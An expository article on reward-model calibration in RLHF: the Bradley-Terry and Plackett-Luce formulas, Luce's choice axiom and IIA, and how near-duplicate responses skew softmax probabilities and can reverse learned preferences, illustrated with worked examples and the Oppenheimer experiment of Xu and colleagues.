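# Calibration of reward models that rank several similar responses

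## Background: from reward scores to choice probabilities

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, trained so that the responses people prefer get higher numbers. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model learns to produce responses that score well, and to pick the best of several sampled responses. The order of the scores is enough to pick a response, but not to estimate how likely people are to agree with the pick. Reward models don't output that probability. It has to be calculated from the scores with a formula that holds only if people choose in the way the formula assumes.

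*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" in an experiment on reward learning. Suppose a language model produces three responses to this prompt, and a reward model gives them scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Response A, with the highest score, says "no" and adds a sentence about the Manhattan Project. Response B is a one-line "no". Response C says "no" only after a paragraph on Oppenheimer's career. The scores alone don't tell us whether a person who sees all three would pick A half the time or nine times in ten, because they aren't probabilities.

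### Training on comparisons

The usual training data are pairs. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, developers start from an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. They then adjust the weights to lower this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

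loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. The training comparisons therefore give no basis for concluding that a response scoring 1.0 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 0.4 on another.

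The loss does determine the size of the difference between two scores. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one kind of response to another, and the model gives that preference probability q. The average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. That corresponds to a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So training on pairs pushes the model towards correct probabilities for pairs like those in the training data, though how close it gets depends on the data and on overfitting. Training on pairs gives no direct information about how people choose when they see three responses at once.

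### The two formulas

The function inside the loss is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for turning two scores into a probability. For responses with scores a and b:

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b)

In the Oppenheimer example, A scores 0.5 higher than B, so the probability of choosing A over B is 0.622. B also scores 0.5 higher than C, so the probability of choosing B over C is the same. A scores 1.0 higher than C, which gives a probability of 0.731 for choosing A over C.

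For longer lists the standard extension is the Plackett-Luce model. It starts with the choice of a single best item from a set S, using a formula known in machine learning as the softmax:

P(i from S) = e^r(i) / Σ e^r(j), summing over every j in S

The exponentials of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which add up to 5.367. Dividing each by the sum gives A a probability of 0.506, B 0.307 and C 0.186. If the formula is right, about half of people would pick A, which answers the opening question. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that economists call the same formula "logit choice", while neuroscientists and psychologists call it "softmax".

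To get a full ranking, Plackett-Luce removes the winner, applies the softmax to what remains, and repeats. The probability of a ranking is the product of the steps. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, writes it as

P(ranking) = Π over places k of e^r(item in place k) / Σ e^r(items in places k and below)

With three items there are six possible rankings. The last step always has probability 1, since only one item is left.

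| Ranking | First place | Second place, from the remaining two | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.506 | 0.622 | 0.315 |
| A, C, B | 0.506 | 0.378 | 0.191 |
| B, A, C | 0.307 | 0.731 | 0.225 |
| B, C, A | 0.307 | 0.269 | 0.083 |
| C, A, B | 0.186 | 0.622 | 0.116 |
| C, B, A | 0.186 | 0.378 | 0.070 |

The most likely ranking follows the order of the scores, but its probability is less than a third. The table also agrees with the pairwise figures, since A ranks above B in three rows and their probabilities add up to the Bradley-Terry value (0.315 + 0.191 + 0.116 = 0.622).

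With two items, Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry. The first choice has probability e^a / (e^a + e^b) and the second has probability 1, so their product is the pairwise formula.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the softmax in 1959 from a condition on choices, with no mention of scores. Take a set T and a smaller set S inside it. Luce's choice axiom is that the probability of choosing an item from S equals the probability of choosing it from T, given that the choice from T lands somewhere in S:

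P(i from S) = P(i from T) / Σ P(j from T), summing over every j in S

If we remove response C from the example, the axiom gives A a probability of 0.506 / (0.506 + 0.307) = 0.622, the same as Bradley-Terry gave. Yellott (1977) restates Luce's main result in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. When no probability is exactly zero or one, choices satisfy the axiom if and only if each item has a positive value v such that people choose items in proportion to their values. These values are unique up to multiplication by a constant. If we write v as e^r, this rule is the softmax, and multiplying every v by a constant adds a constant to every r. The training loss couldn't determine that added constant either.

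The property that matters most for reward models follows in two lines:

P(A from S) / P(B from S) = (e^a / Σ) ÷ (e^b / Σ)

= e^(a − b)

The sum in the softmax denominator cancels when we divide one choice probability by another, so the odds of A against B don't depend on the other items in the set. They are 1.65 to 1 with or without C, and still 1.65 to 1 in a set of fifty. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Some texts, including the University of Chicago course slides *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), take it as an axiom and derive the softmax from it.

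Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, note that Plackett-Luce follows from the choice axiom together with a separate ranking postulate, which is roughly that people rank by choosing the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on down. Someone who starts by eliminating the worst item and works upwards will generally produce different ranking frequencies. Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, tested both assumptions by asking people to compare or rank occupations by prestige. People can satisfy the axiom when they choose but violate the postulate when they rank, so a formula that works for first choices may still fail for whole rankings.

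### Arrow's condition has the same name

IIA has a different meaning in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine many people's rankings into one social ranking. There, IIA requires that the social order of A and B depend only on how each person orders A and B.

Scoring options by rank can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose five voters rank three options, and each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second. Three voters rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. The two voters then change their ranking to B, A, C. A now wins by 8 points to 7, even though no voter has changed whether they prefer A or B.

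Arrow's theorem is about combining rankings and doesn't involve probabilities. Luce's condition describes how often people choose each item, and a population can satisfy or violate it whether or not anyone aggregates their votes. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't show that reward model probabilities are wrong.

There is also a version for a single person, which *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* illustrates with a joke. Groucho orders the steak, hears the waiter tell someone else at the table that there is no fish tonight, and says that in that case he'll have the chicken. Classical theory considers this irrational. But a crowd can violate Luce's condition even when every member has a fixed and sensible ranking, and it will when some of the responses are near-duplicates.

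### Where the softmax comes from, and what it needs

In a random utility model, each person gives response i a utility of r(i) + ε(i) and picks the response with the highest utility. The score r(i) is the same for everyone, while ε(i) reflects individual differences, such as an interest in physics history or being in a hurry.

Suppose each ε(i) is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The result is exactly the softmax. Yellott gives a short proof, crediting the result to Holman and Marley:

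1. Write v(i) = e^r(i) and ε(i) = −log Y(i). If ε(i) is Gumbel, then Y(i) is an exponential waiting time with rate 1.
2. The utility is now log( v(i) / Y(i) ), which is highest for the response with the smallest Y(i) / v(i).
3. Y(i) / v(i) is itself an exponential waiting time, with rate v(i). So the choice works like a set of alarm clocks running at different rates, where the person picks the response whose clock rings first.
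4. The probability density for clock i ringing at time y, with all the others still silent, is v(i) e^(−v(i)y) multiplied by e^(−v(j)y) for every other j.
5. Integrating over all y gives v(i) / Σ v(j), which is the softmax.

The clocks also give the ranking formula. If an exponential clock hasn't rung yet, its remaining waiting time has the same distribution as when it started. So after the first ring, second place follows the softmax over the remaining items.

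Step 4 multiplies the separate probabilities, which is valid only if the noise terms are independent. Independence means that a person who likes A more than expected is no more likely than anyone else to like B more than expected. This is hard to believe when the two responses share most of their content.

The Gumbel shape seems to matter less than the independence of the noise terms, at least for pairs. Thurstone's older model in psychology uses normal noise, and Yellott reports that Luce's own 1959 table showed virtually identical predictions from the two models for pair comparisons. Some correlation is also harmless. If the normal noise terms are all correlated to the same degree, they behave like independent terms plus one shared term. The shared term cancels, so an annotator in a generous mood likes all three responses more but makes the same choice. Correlation causes problems when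 two responses share something that the third lacks.

A thought experiment in Yellott's paper makes the same point with drinks. A person chooses first among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Yellott proves that among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k. But the argument requires the same number of copies of every drink, whereas eight samples from a language model could easily be six wordings of one answer and two of another.

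Economists have questioned IIA for decades. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) called it "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model that allows for correlation between the alternatives. Nagpal makes a related argument using the statistics of survival times. When annotators are divided, as on polarizing subjects, models in the Plackett-Luce family will probably misestimate their preferences. The argument is theoretical, and the short paper includes no experiment to test it.

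### Reward models satisfy IIA whether or not people do

A standard reward model scores each response separately, so r(A) depends only on the prompt and response A. If a softmax converts these scores into probabilities, the odds of A against B are e^(a − b) in every candidate set, as derived above. More training data or a larger network can't change this. For the odds to vary with the candidate set, either the score must depend on the other candidates or something other than the softmax must convert scores into probabilities.

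So the useful test is whether people's choices satisfy IIA, not whether the reward model does. Xu and colleagues argue that people's choices between texts don't, because any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. Their example about synonyms is persuasive for exact synonyms, but it doesn't show how large the violation is for ordinary samples, which resemble each other more loosely.

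### Calibration and accuracy

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For pairs, this means that among all the pairs where the model gives the first response probability p, people prefer the first response in a fraction p of cases. For first choices from a set, it means that among all the responses to which the model gives probability p of being the favourite, a fraction p are the favourite. (For full rankings there are several definitions, which differ in strength.)

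Accuracy is simply how often people prefer the response with the higher score. Suppose developers set aside 300 comparisons to check a reward model, with these results:

| Score difference | Pairs | People prefer the higher-scored response | Observed frequency | Predicted probability | Predicted probability after tripling all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 124 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
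| 1.0 | 100 | 73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The original model is calibrated on these pairs. Multiplying every score by 3 keeps the responses in the same order, so accuracy stays at 197 out of 300, or 66%. But the probabilities all change, and the model becomes badly overconfident. Where it gives 95%, people agree 73% of the time. In the Oppenheimer example, tripling the scores raises A's chance of being the first choice from 0.506 to 0.786 and lowers C's from 0.186 to 0.039. In the random utility model, this is the same as shrinking everyone's personal noise to a third of its size.

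The training loss does differ, averaging 0.637 on these 300 pairs for the original scores and 0.800 for the tripled ones. The tripled model ranks about two thirds of the pairs correctly, yet its loss is worse than that of a model that answered 50% every time (0.693). A developer who only uses the reward model to pick the top response would never notice, because tripling the scores doesn't change which response scores highest.

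A reward model can also be calibrated without being accurate. If the two responses in each pair appear in random order, a model that always gives the first one a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

Good calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee good calibration on larger sets. Suppose the three pairwise probabilities in the Oppenheimer example are exactly right, and everyone has a consistent ranking of A, B and C. The softmax gives 0.506 as the share of people who rank A first, but the pairwise probabilities allow any share from 0.354 to 0.622. The share is lowest if nobody ranks A last, and highest if everybody who prefers A to B also prefers A to C. Every population in that range would give the same results in a pairwise test, so 0.506 follows only if we also assume IIA.

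## What similarity between responses does to the probabilities

### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960, in a review of the book that had introduced it the year before. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, retell his example of a person choosing between three records, a Debussy suite and two equally good performances of the same Beethoven symphony. Someone who picks Debussy over either Beethoven record about half the time should still pick it about half the time when all three are available, because a second Beethoven record offers nothing new to a person in the mood for Debussy. But under Luce's axiom, adding the second Beethoven record must reduce Debussy's share.

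Economists usually illustrate this with buses. Suppose half of all travellers take the train and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus. Travellers don't care about colour, so the odds of red against blue are 1 to 1. Under IIA, the odds of the red bus against the train also stay at 1 to 1, so each option must get a third of travellers. The train's share would therefore fall from a half to a third, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour.

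Similarity can even change which option is most likely to be chosen. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives an example with three buses of different colours, where 60% of people prefer any single bus to the train. When all four are available, each bus gets 20% and the train gets 40%. The train is then the most popular choice, although it loses to each bus in a pair. A softmax cannot reproduce this with any fixed scores, because it gives the higher-scoring of two items the higher probability in every set that contains both.

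Xu and colleagues illustrate the objection with a text example. The messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet. Half the population prefers dogs, and the other half prefers cats and doesn't mind which of the two words they get. A reward model that has learned these preferences gives all three messages the same score, so the softmax assigns each a probability of 1/3. The actual shares are 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 each for "cat" and "feline".

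The population in this example consists of types. Each type likes one category of messages and picks at random within it, so a category's total share depends only on how many people like it, and its messages divide that share equally. The softmax's error therefore grows with the number of duplicates. Suppose a developer samples sixteen responses to a prompt, and fifteen are rewordings of one answer while the last gives a different answer that half of people prefer. All sixteen have equal scores, so the softmax gives each a probability of 1/16, but the true probability is 1/2 for the distinct response and 1/30 for each rewording.

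Raising the distinct response's score doesn't solve the problem, because no single set of scores can give the right probabilities for both the pairs and the full set. For the softmax to give the distinct response a probability of 1/2, its score would have to exceed the others by log 15, or about 2.7. With that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 94% chance of beating any one of the rewordings, but the true figure is 50%.

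### Partial similarity

Two samples from a language model might make the same argument with different examples, so people who like one usually like the other. A random utility model can represent this with correlated personal noise terms. The arithmetic is easiest with normal noise instead of Gumbel noise.

Take three responses whose utilities X₁, X₂ and X₃ vary from person to person. All three have the same mean and a variance of 1. Responses 1 and 2 are similar, so X₁ and X₂ have correlation ρ, while X₃ is independent of both. Response 3 is a person's first choice when X₃ − X₁ and X₃ − X₂ are both positive. The probability of this follows in four steps:

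1. Each difference has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The covariance of the two differences is 1 + ρ. The 1 comes from X₃, which appears in both, and the ρ comes from X₁ and X₂.
3. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the differences, (1 + ρ)/2.
4. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation r are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). To see why, stretch the axes until the joint distribution is the same in every direction. The region where both are positive becomes a wedge with angle π/2 + arcsin(r), and its probability is that angle divided by the full circle, 2π.

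Putting steps 3 and 4 together:

P(response 3 first) = 1/4 + arcsin( (1 + ρ)/2 ) / (2π)

At ρ = 0 the arcsine is π/6 and the probability is 1/3, the same as under the softmax. At ρ = 1 the arcsine is π/2 and the probability is 1/2, which is Debreu's answer.

The table below adds the case of sixteen responses, where one is distinct and the other fifteen have correlation ρ with each other. This case has no equally simple formula, so the last column gives numerical approximations. In every row, the softmax probability is 0.333 for three responses and 0.063 for sixteen, because the scores are always equal.

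| Correlation ρ between the similar responses | Distinct response first, out of 3 | Distinct response first, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.428 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.464 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

With three responses, moderate similarity (a correlation of 0.5) raises the distinct response's probability from 0.333 to 0.385, an error small enough for many applications. With sixteen responses, the same correlation nearly triples the distinct response's probability.

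The last column also shows that the calculation with exact duplicates exaggerates the effect of similarity. Even at ρ = 0.8, which is strong similarity, the distinct response is the first choice of 28% of people, not the 50% that exact duplicates would give. Each of the fifteen similar responses still has some independent noise, so the group has fifteen chances to include one that a particular person especially likes. Treating loosely similar responses as copies would therefore overcorrect for their similarity. The right probability depends on ρ, which probably varies a lot between prompts. For example, sixteen answers to a factual question are likely to be more alike than sixteen poems.

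### What pairwise comparisons can and can't reveal

The pairwise probabilities behind the table are all exactly 1/2 for any value of ρ, because the means are equal and each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A reward model trained on unlimited, error-free comparisons of these responses would give them all the same score and be perfectly calibrated on pairs, but its softmax probability for the distinct response could still be wrong by a factor of eight.

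Collecting more comparisons of the same responses doesn't help, because populations with ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.95 produce identical data. Rescaling the scores doesn't help either, because equal scores stay equal. ρ affects the data only when people choose from three or more responses at once, or when some responses differ in average quality.

Differences in quality help because correlation then affects pairs as well. For responses A and B with mean utilities a and b, and the same normal noise as before,

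P(A over B) = Φ( (a − b) / √(2(1 − ρ)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) shows that this formula is one case of a general pattern, in which the probability depends on the difference in value divided by a distance between the items. Nested logit, a version of the softmax that groups similar items, is another case.

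Suppose the difference in means is 0.2. People then prefer the better response 56% of the time at ρ = 0, 67% at ρ = 0.9, and 92% at ρ = 0.99. Similar responses share most of their noise, which cancels in a comparison, so a small advantage decides more of the choices.

Similarity between responses can make Bradley-Terry inaccurate even on pairs. Suppose A and B have equal means, and A′ is a revision of A with a mean 0.2 higher and a correlation of 0.9 with A. B is independent of both. Then people choose A′ over A 67% of the time, A over B 50%, and A′ over B 56%. To match the first two rates, a reward model has to score A′ about 0.72 above A and score A and B equally. It then predicts that people choose A′ over B 67% of the time, which is higher than the actual 56%.

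If the two kinds of comparison were equally common in a test set, a model that gave A′ a 61% chance in both would look calibrated, because the observed frequencies average to 61%. But it would be underconfident about the similar pair and overconfident about the dissimilar one.

He and Natenzon trace a more extreme version to Luce and Suppes, who credited it to L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and still can't when the shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. But when asked to choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell. The equivalent for text would be a response and a copy with one spelling mistake corrected. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected copy to the original, but the correction would win over few of the people who preferred a completely different response.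 Bradley-Terry can represent near-unanimous agreement only as a large difference in score, so the corrected copy must also have much higher odds than the original against every other response.

The bicycle example violates strong transitivity. Under this condition, if people prefer A to B and B to C, each at least half the time, then they prefer A to C at least as often as the more frequent of those two preferences. Every set of Bradley-Terry probabilities satisfies this condition, so a clear violation in pairwise data is evidence that similarity, or something else that a single score can't represent, is affecting the choices.

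He and Natenzon prove that in their model such a violation also shows which of two items is closer to a third. If people choose i over j more often than i over k, and i over k more often than j over k, with all three figures at least one half, then i must be closer to j than to k. In the example with A, A′ and B, this correctly identifies A′ as closer to A than to B. But it doesn't show how much closer, and pairwise choices from a finite list of items don't determine the distances without further assumptions.

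Additional assumptions allow more to be inferred from pairwise choices. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) assumes that the analyst can observe each item's attributes and that utility is a linear function of them. It separates vertical differentiation, meaning differences in quality that people agree about, from horizontal differentiation, meaning differences in kind that divide people. In its model, pairwise choices identify both, each on its own scale. People split 50–50 between two options of equal utility however different the options are, so information about their horizontal differentiation has to come from comparisons with other options.

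Applying this to reward models would require attributes for text. The network's internal representation of each response is an obvious candidate, but people's utilities may not be linear in it, and distances in it may not match the differences people care about.

### Evidence from rectangles, and why text may differ

In 1969, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo tested how similarity affects choices between two options. They showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked them to pick the one with the larger area. The researchers He and Natenzon reproduce the results for three of the rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and when these were paired, people chose each half the time. The third was slightly larger than both. People correctly picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape and 67% of the time over the one with a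 less similar shape, even though the difference in area was the same.

These figures violate strong transitivity, which would require at least 85% in both cases. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, describe strong transitivity as logically equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives. Their independence condition is weaker than Luce's. Luce's formula implies strong transitivity, but other models satisfy it too. The rectangle results therefore contradict Bradley-Terry and every other model in which choices depend only on one fixed value per item.

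Other kinds of choice show the same pattern. In an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), 21 Caltech undergraduates chose between simple lotteries. The researchers adjusted a risky and a safe lottery until each student was about equally likely to choose either, then added a lottery that was plainly better than the safe one. Students chose the added lottery over the safe one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, propose more generally that options are easier to compare when they share features or when one comes close to being better in every respect. Their measures of difficulty predicted errors and inconsistency in experiments on pairwise choice.

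Text may not behave the same way. Tversky and Russo held the difference in area constant while they varied the shapes, and Shubatt and Yang's claim about shared features also applies to a fixed difference in value. But two near-duplicates from a language model usually differ very little in quality, so the numerator in the formula for pairs shrinks along with the denominator, and people may be close to indifferent.

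Inattention could have a similar effect. A person can take in two rectangles at a glance, but has to read two long answers closely to notice that one has a wrong date in the third paragraph. Annotators who skim will miss it and guess. Suppose a fraction g of them guess on the similar pair from the earlier example, where careful readers prefer the better response 67% of the time. The observed frequency becomes

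g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × 0.67

When g is about two thirds, this falls to 56%, the same as for the dissimilar pair. If even more annotators guessed on similar pairs, and nobody guessed on dissimilar ones, similarity would appear to make choices less decisive. Two thirds is a lot of guessing for short answers, though perhaps not for two 1,000-word essays that differ in one sentence. We can't tell from the experiments with rectangles and lotteries which effect is stronger in preference data for language models, and the answer may depend on the task.

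### Elimination by aspects

The correlated-noise model represents similarity with a number, ρ, but doesn't explain where it comes from. Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed a process that does. Each item is a set of aspects, such as "short", "mentions the Manhattan Project" or "friendly tone", and each aspect has a weight. A person then chooses as follows:

1. Pick one aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, from those that some but not all of the remaining items have.
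2. Eliminate every item that lacks it.
3. Repeat until one item is left.

Kohli and Jedidi apply the process to Debreu's records. The four aspects are "Beethoven", "Debussy", and one distinguishing feature for each of the two Beethoven recordings, such as its orchestra. Let the weights be 1.1 for Beethoven, 1 for Debussy and 0.05 for each orchestra, for a total of 2.2.

The probability that the person starts with "Beethoven" and eliminates the Debussy record is 1.1/2.2 = 0.5. The person then chooses between the two Beethoven records by orchestra, so each gets 0.25 by this route. The probability that the person starts with "Debussy" and chooses that record is 1/2.2 = 0.455. For each orchestra, the probability that the person starts with it and chooses its record is 0.05/2.2 = 0.023. In total, the Debussy record gets 0.455 and each Beethoven record gets 0.25 + 0.023 = 0.273.

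If only one Beethoven record is available, the probability of choosing it over Debussy is 1.15/2.15, or 0.535. Each Beethoven record is therefore more likely to be chosen than Debussy in a pair, but less likely in the set of three, as happened with the buses. A softmax with scores that match the pairwise probabilities would give Debussy 0.303 in the set of three.

An aspect that every remaining item has can't eliminate anything, so shared aspects drop out of the comparison. For a pair, the probability of choosing A is the weight of the aspects only A has, divided by the total weight of the aspects that only one of the two has. Suppose A's aspects weigh 3 in total and B's weigh 2.5. If they share nothing, A wins with probability 3/5.5, or 55%. If they share aspects weighing 2, A wins with probability 1/1.5, or 67%. Tversky and Russo found this pattern. If A has everything B has and something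 more, like the bicycle with the bell, A wins every time.

Kohli and Jedidi prove that this process gives the same probabilities as adding independent Gumbel noise to the value of each aspect and having people use the aspects in order of their noisy values. The noise is independent across aspects rather than whole responses, so two responses that share an aspect also share its noise. If each response has a single aspect of its own, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax.

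Gul and colleagues propose a related model, the attribute rule, where a person first picks an attribute and then picks one of the items that have it. One of their examples has no near-duplicates. Airline R flies to two destinations, airline S flies only to the first, and airline T flies only to the second. A traveller is equally likely to want either destination and doesn't care about the airline. In a pairwise choice, the traveller picks R over either S or T with probability 3/4. When all three are available, the attribute rule gives R a probability of 1/2, whereas a softmax that matches the pairwise probabilities gives it 3/5.

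The same could happen when a candidate set contains a long response that covers two points and two shorter responses that cover one point each. The softmax would overestimate the long response's probability. No two of the three responses are alike, so checking the set for near-duplicates would not catch this.

Gul and colleagues also argue that whether two options are duplicates depends on the person's choices, not on the options' physical properties. For text, this means that overlap in wording is at best a rough guide to ρ. "Cat" and "feline" share no letters, but they are near-duplicates for someone who wants to hear about cats. "Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize" and "Oppenheimer never won a Nobel Prize" share most of their words, but anyone who wants a correct answer will strongly prefer one of them.

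Correlated noise and elimination by aspects are both random utility models, and in all such models, adding an item can't increase the probability of choosing one that was already there. Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, discusses behaviour that breaks this rule, such as the attraction effect, where adding an inferior version of an option makes the original more popular. In his model, people are unsure how good the options are and learn most from easy comparisons. If annotators behave like this, adding a slightly worse copy of a response could increase the original's share instead of splitting it, in which case no value of ρ would fit the data.

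### Three kinds of correlation

So far, correlation has meant a relationship between people's tastes. Two other things can also make responses "correlated", and they affect the probabilities differently.

- **Shared tastes among people.** Keep two responses fixed and ask many people about them. The correlation between their reactions to the two is ρ, and it is the kind that can violate IIA.
- **Repetition in the sampler's output.** Keep the prompt fixed and sample from the language model again and again. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the language model produces one category of message 80% of the time, although only 60% of people prefer that category. The draws are statistically independent, but a set of ten will contain eight from the same category on average. Repetition doesn't change anyone's preferences. It changes how many similar responses end up in the same candidate set.
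- **Shared errors of the reward model.** Keep the responses and the people fixed, and train the reward model again on different data. If it tends to overrate two similar responses in the same training runs, its errors are correlated. This can happen even if people satisfy IIA exactly, and it matters mainly for choosing the highest-scoring sample.

In the example with sixteen responses, the large error arose only because people's reactions to the rewordings were correlated and one answer was repeated more often than the other. If eight responses had given each answer, and half of people had preferred each, every response would have had a true share of 1/16. The softmax would then have been right, even with exact duplicates within each group. It would also have been right if people's reactions to the fifteen rewordings had been unrelated (ρ = 0).

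The scores for a single candidate set are not enough to determine any of the three. Two responses can have the same score because equal numbers of people prefer each, as with "dog" and "cat", or because nobody can tell them apart, as with "cat" and "feline".

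## Choosing training data: pairs, single choices or full rankings

Annotators can compare responses two at a time, pick a favourite from a larger set, or rank the whole set. If people chose and ranked exactly as Plackett-Luce assumes, enough data of any kind would lead to the same scores, and developers could collect whichever was cheapest. When sets contain near-duplicates, data from the same people can lead to different scores depending on the format, and sometimes to a different order of responses.

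### How the majority's favourite can lose

The founding result comes from a paper on RLHF and IIA that Xu and colleagues posted in 2023 and revised in 2024. In their model, 60% of people like only type 1 messages and 40% like only type 2. Each person picks at random among messages of the type they like, as in the earlier example with "dog", "cat" and "feline".

Suppose 60% of people prefer type 1 messages to type 2, and a set contains two messages of type 1 and one of type 2. The 60% split their choices evenly, so each type 1 message gets a share of 0.3 and the type 2 message gets 0.4. To reproduce these shares, a softmax has to score type 2 higher by log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. The reward model therefore learns the wrong order, since most people would choose the type 1 message in a pair, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

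Their Proposition 4 covers sets that a language model fills by random sampling. Let ζ be the probability that a sampled message is of type 1, and n the number of messages in a set. Then define

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

For sets of three or more, a reward model trained on unlimited choices scores type 2 higher if the share of people who prefer type 1 is below F. A language model trained to maximize that reward ends up producing only type 2.

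F is the average share of type 1 messages in sets that contain both types. (We can't learn which type people prefer from sets with only one type.) If both types had equal scores, the softmax would predict that people choose a type 1 message in a fraction F of these mixed sets. If people choose type 1 less often than that, training pushes its score below that of type 2.

In the paper's simulations, ζ is 0.8. With n = 3, a set has two type 1 messages and one type 2 message with probability 0.384, and one type 1 message and two type 2 messages with probability 0.096. Among sets containing both types, the average share of type 1 is therefore (0.384 × 2/3 + 0.096 × 1/3) / 0.48 = 0.6.

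| Messages per set | Threshold F when ζ = 0.8 | Outcome when 60% prefer type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Type 1 scores higher |
| 3 | 0.60 | Scores are equal |
| 4 | 0.66 | Type 2 scores higher |
| 8 | 0.76 | Type 2 scores higher |

Pairs are safe in this model because a mixed pair always has one message of each type, so F is 1/2 regardless of the sampler. With triples, the 60% majority exactly equals the threshold, so the proposition doesn't apply. With sets of four, the learned scores imply that 57% of people prefer a type 2 message to a type 1 message, but the true figure is 40%.

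The threshold rises as the language model gets better at producing what most people want. If 95% of its samples were of type 1, F for sets of four would be 0.73, and even a 70% majority would lose.

The claim that the language model ends up producing only type 2 depends on how Xu and colleagues scale the reward. RLHF normally includes a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, but they multiply the reward by the number of data points, so the penalty becomes negligible as the data grow. With a fixed penalty of weight β, training multiplies the odds of type 2 by e^(score gap/β). With the gap of 0.29 from the example with three messages, a language model that starts at 20% type 2 would move to 25% if β were 1, and to 82% if β were 0.1. The reward model has the order wrong in both cases, but it does more damage when developers optimize harder against it.

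Similar responses can still distort some training methods when the data are pairs. In inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences, the language model's own log-probability for a message serves as its score. Suppose 60% of people prefer type 1 messages to type 2, and there are 10 messages of type 1 and 100 of type 2. To match the 60–40 split in pairs, each type 1 message needs 1.5 times the probability of each type 2 message. Type 1 messages together then get only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

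### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on real reward models, using the question about Oppenheimer's Nobel Prize. They sampled 200 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and 200 from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. They used half of the answers for training and validation and half for testing.

GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each query, the researchers told it to look for a concise answer with probability 0.3 and an informative one with probability 0.7. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, no matter how many GPT-4 answers it could choose from.

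They built two training sets of 800 queries, one with pairs of answers (one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4) and the other with sets of four (one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4). On each, they trained a reward model based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated annotators about 70% of the time. The one trained on sets of four agreed less than half the time and tended to give the GPT-3.5 answers higher scores.

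The theory predicts this reversal. In a set of four, the concise answer gets about 30% of the choices and each informative one gets about 23%, so the softmax gives the concise answer the higher score.

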